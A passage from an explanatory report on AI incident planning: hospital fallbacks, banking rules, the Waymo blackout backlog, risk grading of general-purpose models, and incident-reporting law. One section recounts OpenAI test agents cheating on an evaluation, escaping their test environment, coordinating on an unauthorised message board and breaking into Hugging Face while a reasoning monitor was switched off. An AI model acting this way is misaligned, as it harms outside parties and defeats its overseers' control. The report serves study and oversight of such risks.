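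Manual operation needs enough people. If a ward has 30 patients and each check takes three minutes, one nurse needs 90 minutes to finish a round and two need 45. With only one nurse free, the hospital would have to compare the lactate averages every 15 minutes to stay within the limit. The nurses also need paper forms and a list of phone numbers, neither of which should be stored only on the server that has failed.

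### Stopping the system and keeping the evidence

Someone on duty needs the authority to switch the system off without first finding a manager. The hospital can give this authority to many people, because a needless stop only means some extra rounds. A bank would probably restrict it to a duty manager if stopping the filter also stopped payments. Both organisations should promise not to punish a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. A second person should check that the cause is gone before the system is restarted.

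*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. It helps if a new version caused the problem and the organisation has kept the old model together with its thresholds and data formats. It doesn't help if a laboratory has changed its units, because the old model would misread the figures too. Staff therefore have to check whether the system or its surroundings changed. Rollback also leaves past decisions in place, so a bank whose signature checker accepted forgeries still has to review the contracts.

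Before anyone restarts or replaces the system, the engineer should copy the failed version with its settings, data and logs, and write down who did what and when. A restart can erase some of this evidence, and systems often overwrite logs after a few days. If copying takes 20 minutes, a working fallback can run in the system's place during that time.

Some failures also involve police, firefighters or ambulance crews. These responders need a phone number for someone who can move or disable the machine, and instructions for doing it by hand. The operator also needs a number for reaching the responders. The line has to handle many calls at once, because it may matter only when everybody is calling.

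### An example from banking

Much of this is law for banks and insurers in the EU. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the information and communication technology (ICT) of financial companies. In December 2025 BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, published non-binding guidance on ICT risks in the use of AI. The guidance treats an AI system as part of a company's ICT and covers it from development to retirement, so DORA's ordinary duties apply to an AI fraud filter as they do to a payment server.

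Under DORA, a bank must carry out a business impact analysis, set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, and define early warning indicators. It must test its continuity plans at least once a year. DORA adds duties for a "critical or important function", one whose disruption would seriously damage the bank's finances or the continuity of its services. If an outside company supplies the technology for such a function, the bank needs a plan for leaving that supplier. After a major incident, the bank must review how quickly staff responded and how well they escalated the problem and communicated.

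A bank can match its failure analysis to these duties almost line by line. Silent failures are again the weak point. DORA is mainly about outages, cyberattacks and damaged data. If a filter starts to decline the cards of customers with foreign names after an update, the bank sees no interruption of service. The bank should therefore define its own triggers for wrong outputs, such as a sudden difference in refusal rates between groups of customers, and set recovery times for these failures too.

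### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, already had a fallback, an incident team and a hotline for emergency crews.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request a "confirmation check" from a remote assistant and wait for the reply before it crosses. This is a sensible fallback when only one car needs a check and the assistant answers promptly. But on one day when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, a surge in requests created a backlog.

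In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state bodies that regulate robotaxis, Waymo (2026) gave the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down |
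| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the removal of cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. The count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, so it overstates the number of cars waiting at dark signals.

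Some accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, cited "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" in its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar number. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 robotaxis had entered the area and some had stopped more than once. The figures for cars that people had to retrieve are closer. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and emergency crews made two, and SFCTA reports at least 63.

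Where the stops happened matters more than how many there were. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand.

City staff also had trouble reaching the company. The head of the Department of Emergency Management told the hearing that her staff had called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an investigation of city records by the magazine Fast Company, in which a city spokesperson says that most of those 53 minutes were on hold. The 31 calls do not include 911 calls from the public. The department's head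 said that dispatchers had received "multiple reports" about driverless cars, which does not specify a number.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The blackout thus impaired both the fallback and the hotline meant for when the fallback fails. A personal call to Waymo's chief executive worked better. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says he phoned her and asked her to get the cars off the road, and that the company complied.

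Two reasons for the late suspension came up at the hearing. Waymo's protocol was to bring passengers to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips immediately, and PG&E had underestimated how long it would take to restore power. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours, but the city's emergency chief said that trouble began almost immediately. Either way, a plan triggered by widespread signal failures could have started the response well before five o'clock. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send these requests less often.

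### Safe for one car but not for a fleet

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose the assistants can clear 80 requests a minute and 120 arrive. The queue grows by 40 a minute, so after 15 minutes 600 cars are waiting, and a car that asks now will wait 600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes. In general, with λ requests arriving and μ cleared each minute, the delay after t minutes is

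(λ − μ) · t / μ.

As long as fewer than 80 requests arrive, the assistants keep up and the service looks healthy, so the company may see little warning before the limit. The formula exaggerates a long overload, because a waiting car sends no further requests and the queue can't exceed the size of the fleet. However, stopped cars add to the congestion, which can cause more cars to request help.

An early trigger makes the queue much faster to clear. After two minutes, the delay reaches one minute and 80 cars are waiting. If the company reacts then by telling the cars about the blackout, and requests fall to 60 a minute, the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and is gone in four minutes. If the company waits 15 minutes before doing the same, clearing the queue takes another 30 minutes. Hiring can't replace an early trigger, because if each assistant clears two requests a minute, the company would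 need 20 more of them at their desks almost at once.

An analysis of a single car would miss this problem because it would record only that the car stops and a passenger loses a minute, which deserves a low severity score. If cars needed help at random, a hundred of them would almost never need it in the same minute. A blackout makes them all need help at the same time, which is a common-cause failure.

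The problem was easy to overlook because, by Waymo's account, the confirmation checks it introduced early in its deployment had worked in smaller outages. This was good evidence that a car could cross a dark junction, but not that the assistants could serve a large fleet in a large outage. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. A company manager told the hearing that Waymo could increase the supply of assistance as demand rose, but it evidently did not do so fast enough in December.

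Teams should therefore ask, for every fallback, what happens if all copies of the system use it at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup operations would help with a shortage of remote operators, but not if the phone network failed. The cars would also need a fallback that requires no help, such as leaving the traffic lane and parking while they still can.

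### New rules, and the same problem on 4 July

California's regulators first had to find out how many Waymo cars had stalled during the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to give the Public Utilities Commission the number at a conference in January, citing trade secrets. The company disclosed it three weeks later.

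The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that resemble parts of an emergency plan. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies must report when vehicles become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet. A 2024 state law had already called for the 30-second response, so the blackout was not the only reason for the rules. The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

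ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that three days later, dozens of Waymo's cars were stranded again, this time in heavy traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power. Waymo spoke of "several" vehicles. Many people in the area had lost their mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has studied driverless cars for over 20 years, pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once anyway. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that at one junction, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it.

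The rescue plan failed in the same traffic. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks could not reach the cars and that removing some of them took three to four hours. The city's geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage the traffic, did not prevent the gridlock.

Waymo's remedies after December dealt largely with dark traffic signals. On 4 July, the reported causes were congestion, empty batteries and possibly lost connections, so marking a blackout on the map would not have helped. But the effect was much the same, with many cars blocking the road at once. For this reason, emergency planners often plan around effects. A trigger such as "20 cars immobile in one district for five minutes" works whatever the cause, and so does a response such as sending no more cars there.

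The new state rules have a similar gap. They deal well with the hotline failure of December but do less about removing cars that can no longer move. Someone who answers the phone in 30 seconds still cannot get a tow truck through a jam, and a car stuck in that jam cannot leave when ordered to.

Officials have since asked for more. On 8 July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, as News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports. The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448. Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city and withstand surges in traffic. In Congress, Kevin Mullin introduced a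 bill to standardise how robotaxi companies deal with emergency crews, as Maxwell's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026) reports.

Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that a further state rule penalises companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. This gives companies a reason to act, but they should not plan around 30 minutes as a tolerable outage, because a patient in cardiac arrest has only minutes. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the DMV also banned Waymo from state freeways in November 2026, saying that its vehicles posed an "imminent hazard" there after recent incidents.

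### What an incident should change in the analysis

After an incident, the team should revise the row of the analysis that described it, or add a row if none did. The entries below illustrate how the revision might look for the robotaxis and are not taken from Waymo's own analysis.

| | Before the blackout | After the blackout and 4 July |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | One car waits for a reply | Many cars wait at once |
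| Effect | A passenger loses a minute | An ambulance cannot get through |
| Severity (1 to 10) | 2 | 9 |
| Cause | Uncertainty about a signal | Any event that affects a whole district |
| Safeguard | Remote assistant | Parking without help; fewer cars in the district |

The criticality grade may also have to change. A company that considers only one car's delay will give the waiting a low grade, but the cumulation rule of IT-Grundschutz would raise that grade for a whole fleet. A fleet can therefore become more critical as it grows, even if the cars stay the same. The company could review the analysis each time the fleet doubles.

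This review should also cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and ask what prevented the harm. If a planned safeguard prevented it, the event is some evidence that the safeguard works. If only luck did, as when a stalled robotaxi blocks a street that no ambulance happens to need, the team should treat the event almost as if the harm had occurred.

San Francisco had such warnings. In the months before the Public Utilities Commission approved the robotaxi service, the city's transport and fire officials flagged dozens of reports of cars that had stopped and blocked traffic, according to Fortune (2025). Wilkins reports that since 2024, calls from the city's traffic centre to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes. Each call concerned a minor problem, but together they suggested that the company would struggle to handle many at once.

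Incidents can also correct estimates of frequency, though two events say less than people tend to think. Suppose the team had expected a mass stoppage once in five years. The second came 196 days after the first. If such events happen at random at the expected rate, the chance of another one within 196 days is

1 − e^(−196 / 1,825) ≈ 0.10.

That is too likely to refute the estimate, but it is low enough to justify examining it again, especially since the fleet is growing.

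A remedy needs its own failure analysis. Waymo wants its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests for confirmation. This shortens the queue but also removes a human check that may have prevented collisions. Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. If the crossings were independent, the rule of three would put the incident rate below about one in 2,300. However, some of those cars had waited for a person's approval, so the figure does not apply directly to cars that cross without it.

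### Do plans and exercises work?

In a *tabletop exercise*, the people named in a plan talk through an invented emergency, while in a live exercise they carry out the actions. The hospital could feed old lactate results in the wrong unit of measurement to a copy of its alert and measure how long nurses take to see every patient. A robotaxi company could send its assistants hundreds of simulated requests within a few minutes while a colleague rings the emergency hotline.

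The best evidence that written plans help comes from other fields. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-room teams deal with 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest. The teams missed 6 percent of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23 percent without one. That is a large effect, but it comes from simulations with trained teams and well-understood emergencies. Evaluations of hospital disaster exercises provide weaker evidence. Many rely on what participants say they learned, because real disasters are too rare and varied to compare fairly.

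These findings probably carry over to the human part of an AI emergency, such as who calls whom and who may stop the system. They are less useful for predicting how the system will behave, because an update can change its behavior overnight. Most of the evidence on AI systems comes from individual cases, which can show that a plan failed but seldom that it worked.

The San Francisco case shows that effective emergency preparation depends heavily on what people practise. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, and its filing describes a team of incident managers on duty around the clock. The hotline still became overloaded. Koopman argues that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, roads and phone lines at the same time, so testing each problem separately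 would not be enough.

Exercises also show how long the steps in a plan take, which is otherwise a guess. Suppose the hospital's exercise shows that deciding to start manual checks takes 40 minutes instead of 15, because the engineer on duty wants to confirm the fault first. Noticing, deciding and checking then take up to 60 + 40 + 45 = 145 minutes, which is over the limit of 120. The hospital could compare the lactate results every half hour, which brings the total down to 115, or let the nurse in charge start the checks before the engineer is certain.

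## What if the system has no single intended use?

A hospital can plan for the failure of its alert system because it knows what the alerts are for, but the developer of a large language model often doesn't know how its model will be used. It may sell the same *general-purpose model*, which people can apply to many different tasks, to a clinic that summarises referral letters, a bank that answers complaints and a student who wants help with a poem. The grading schemes for defined uses would require the developer to describe and grade thousands of uses. It doesn't know about most of these, because its customers build their own products on the model and seldom explain what those products do.

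Agents make the problem harder because they can cause harm outside the task a user gives them. Suppose a charity asks an agent to reduce its spending on computer services, and the agent shuts down a server that seems idle at night. The server holds the rota for the charity's crisis line. Someone who had assessed the criticality of this use as "cost control" would have considered the risk of wasted money but overlooked the risk of crisis calls going unanswered.

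One response is to grade each deployment separately, and another is to grade the model by the most dangerous things it can do. Some lawmakers want to do both and divide the duties among the companies involved.

### Grading each deployment

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without defined operating conditions, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. She criticises audits that examine a model's general properties without asking where people will use it. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. Developers and auditors would choose an application, describe the conditions in which the system should work, and look for hazards under them. For the clinic, the description might cover typed English letters of up to three pages, with a nurse reading the original whenever a letter mentions medication.

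The natural next step is to hold the deployer to that description. The clinic knows that a summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient, while the bank knows that a clumsy reply to a complaint will usually just annoy a customer. Each can grade its own use with the existing schemes, so the bank doesn't have to pay for protection that only the clinic needs.

But the clinic can't inspect the training data, and it may not know when the developer updates the model. If 500 clinics use the same model, each has to repeat much the same tests after every update. People who want the model's help with a crime won't grade their use, and an unreleased model has no outside deployer to grade its use.

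### Grading the model by what it can do

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, publish frameworks that grade a model by its dangerous capabilities. Each framework sets thresholds, such as the ability to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, and specifies safeguards for models that reach them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security, because the model might be able to carry out such attacks by itself. Astra had no customers yet, so OpenAI could not have graded it by how customers used it.

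California's SB 53 made these frameworks compulsory for large developers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above US$500 million must publish how it sets its thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

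The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also concentrates on severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The code is voluntary, but act legal notes that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act.

The argument for grading capabilities is that a model able to help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever its customers say they will use it for. Only the developer can test and restrict it before anyone else has access.

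This approach misses most everyday harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tool that leaves allergies out of summaries harms patients one at a time, and its model may be far below every threshold. Developers also choose the thresholds themselves. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Two companies could therefore give equally capable models different grades.

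### How risk modelling links a capability to a harm

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a capability is a source of risk, so its score is an input to a risk estimate and not the result. A high score on a test of hacking skills, for example, does not show how many people will suffer from hacking. They find that published risk estimates for advanced AI mostly stop at measuring capabilities. They define *risk modelling* as combining scenario building, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each scenario is.

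Suppose criminals try to break into a country's hospital networks 200 times a year. They succeed in 2 percent of attempts, and one successful break-in in ten interrupts treatment. That makes

200 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4 interruptions a year.

Tests suggest that a new model would raise the success rate to 5 percent. Experts also expect twice as many attempts, because less skilled people could now try. The estimate becomes

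400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 interruptions a year.

Only the 5 percent came from the capability test, which did not measure how many criminals would use the model or how well hospitals would cope. Writing out the scenario also shows ways to reduce the risk without changing the model. If better backups halve the share of break-ins that interrupt treatment, the risk halves too.

Touzet and colleagues warn that such estimates often ignore dependencies between the steps. Suppose half the attempts are against well-run hospitals, where 2 percent succeed and 5 percent of the successful ones interrupt treatment. The other half are against poorly run hospitals, where the figures are 8 and 15 percent. The averages for the two kinds of hospital are still 5 and 10 percent, but the expected number of interruptions is now

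200 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.08 × 0.15 = 2.6.

Multiplying the averages underestimates the risk because the hospitals that are easiest to break into also cope worst.

The number of attempts is the least reliable estimate, because criminals hide their plans. Touzet and colleagues recommend using structured expert judgement, stating the uncertainty openly, and revising the estimates after tests and incidents. They describe one arrangement in which developers would do the modelling, independent experts would audit it, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues also compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Such guarantees are hard to give for a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

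Risk models are therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for proving that a release is acceptable. If the true number of attempts is ten times the estimate, better backups will still halve the harm, but there will be twenty interruptions a year instead of the two that the regulator expected when approving the release.

### Dividing the duties

The EU AI Act uses both kinds of grading. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and tell companies that build on it what they need to know about its capabilities and limits. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also assess its systemic risks. A company that builds a high-risk product on the model takes on the provider's duties for that product. The same applies to an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as a benefit office that uses an ordinary chatbot to decide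 claims.

For the referral letters, a sensible division might look like this:

| Party | What it can find out | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Dangerous capabilities; changes between versions | Test every version, announce changes, collect reports of errors |
| Company that sells the summary tool | Which letters the tool can handle | Grade the use, test the tool, reject unsuitable letters |
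| Clinic | Who relies on the summaries, and for what | Check a sample, keep a fallback, report errors |

The main weakness of this approach is that each party can assume another has done the work. The developer may write that it has not tested the model for medical use, the tool's seller may treat this as a standard disclaimer, and the clinic may take the seller's certificate as proof that somebody tested everything. A small company also has little power to demand test results from a much larger developer. And the approach covers only the parties that buy, sell or use the model, although an agent can harm people with no connection to them.

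### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. As already described, agents running on these models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI says a primary driver was that the agents searched for solutions so that they could cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

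METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

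The agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some of it into a public dataset. They also obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Nobody was physically injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

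OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff repaired the service and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI had a monitor that checks the models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

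OpenAI then isolated the research model, delayed training runs and strengthened the barriers around its tests. It now requires monitoring for training and tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible.

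The independent investigation can't confirm that these measures are adequate. As Greenblatt explains, the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned remedies.

### Would another grade have helped?

The intended use was an internal test that produced a score. A team grading this use by the damage a wrong score could do would have expected some wasted research time and given it a low grade. Its analysis would have left out Hugging Face, which was neither a customer nor a participant. Assessors therefore have to consider everything an agent could reach, as well as the output its user wants.

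A defender of use-based grading could reply that the team would have described the use badly. "Testing a model's ability to attack computers, with fewer safeguards than usual" is more accurate and makes the hazard obvious. Khlaaf's method also includes examining how a system could leave the conditions set for it. This is a fair defence, but the team would need some idea of how capable the model was to judge whether the barriers would hold.

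Grading by capability alone has a different problem, which is that the final grade can come too late. OpenAI ran the tests partly to find out how capable the models were, but the tests themselves were dangerous. A developer therefore needs a provisional grade before testing, and could set one by assuming that a new model is more capable than the best existing one. The same model may also be far more dangerous in one setting than in another. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, although this is the company's own measurement on one kind of test.

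The incident is therefore a good reason to combine the two grades. The capability grade should determine how strong the barriers are, while an analysis of the use should identify who could be harmed if those barriers fail. The law does not yet fully address such incidents. MLex (2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident in the EU.

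### When many services depend on one model

Deployers can each grade the criticality of their own use correctly and still miss a risk they share. Suppose five hospitals use the same model to sort referral letters. Each gives the use a modest criticality grade because it could hire ten temporary clerks to read the letters during an outage. The local agency has 15 clerks, which is enough if only one hospital loses the service. But if the model's provider has an outage, the five hospitals need 50 clerks at once. None of their separate analyses would reveal this common-cause failure.

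Average downtime also doesn't show how many organisations lose service at once. Suppose 1,000 organisations each lose their AI service for eight hours a year. If the outages are independent, about one organisation is without service at any given time, on average. If all of them depend on one provider, all 1,000 could lose service during the same eight hours. Each organisation would record the same amount of downtime in either case.

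An outage on 18 November 2025 shows how hidden such dependence can be. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, uses a machine-learning model to distinguish human visitors from automated programs. Cloudflare reported that a change to a database filled the file listing the model's inputs with duplicate entries. The software normally handled about 60 inputs and could accept no more than 200, so it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. The outage began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

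The affected services included ChatGPT and Claude, which belong to competing companies, so an office that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Cloudflare customers on an older version of its software had no outage, but they had a much less obvious failure. The model's scores were wrong, so websites that blocked suspected bots could have turned away real people.

A faulty model update can be harder still to notice. Suppose a new version of a dictation model gets one dose in 2,000 wrong, and 100 hospitals each dictate 400 doses a day. Each hospital gets one wrong dose every five days on average and may mistake it for a doctor's slip. Together, the hospitals get 20 a day. The provider could recognise the pattern, but only if the hospitals report the errors.

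Providers can limit the damage by introducing an update gradually. If the dictation company updates one hospital first, it should expect one or two wrong doses in the first week instead of 140. But so few errors among 2,800 doses would be easy to miss, so the company should also run both versions on the same recordings and check every dose where they differ. Hospitals can ask for advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version for a while.

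Even a second model from another company is a weak backup if it relies on the same data centre or network. Such shared failures also concern insurers, who can pay for scattered failures out of everyone's premiums, but not if most of their customers claim at once. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley are seeking to exclude AI liabilities that arise from systemic risks.

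The provider, or a regulator with access to its customer list, can assess this shared risk better than any hospital can. It should apply the cumulation rule described earlier and raise the grade when many modest uses depend on one service. A model could then need strong protection against outages even if it has no dangerous capabilities.

### What frontier developers must do in an emergency

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act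 (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that the public can also use.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES has to publish an anonymised overview each year.

A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena read the law the same way, and they also object that the required reports contain too little. A date and a short description would not show how long the developer took to detect the problem or whether it had seen similar incidents before, both important questions in this case. They suggest that developers could send a brief notice during an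 emergency and a fuller report afterwards, so that reporting does not delay the response.

Signatories of the EU GPAI Code of Practice must track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. They must also decide who inside the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At OpenAI, a clear owner for the risk of escape might have connected what one team saw in May with the outage another team handled in July.

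OpenAI has since asked California to go further and require companies to monitor for serious incidents while they train and test their models. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find the cost harder to bear, but that the requirement may still be needed. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring monitoring only for models with dangerous capabilities, whatever the company's size, since a small company that trains such a model can do as much damage as a large one.

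California is considering broader changes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make loss-of-control incidents reportable. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the resulting proposals, which would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training and development, and make companies prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

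A state power to shut down a model would be valuable if the model were attacking other companies' systems, but using it would also cut off every service that depends on the model. If the state stopped a widely used model, hospitals could lose their dictation tools and banks could lose their fraud filters within minutes. Developers should therefore keep a list of customers with critical uses and have an older, safer version ready for them. The shutdown procedure should let staff stop a dangerous test or a single group of agents without switching off the model for everyone else.
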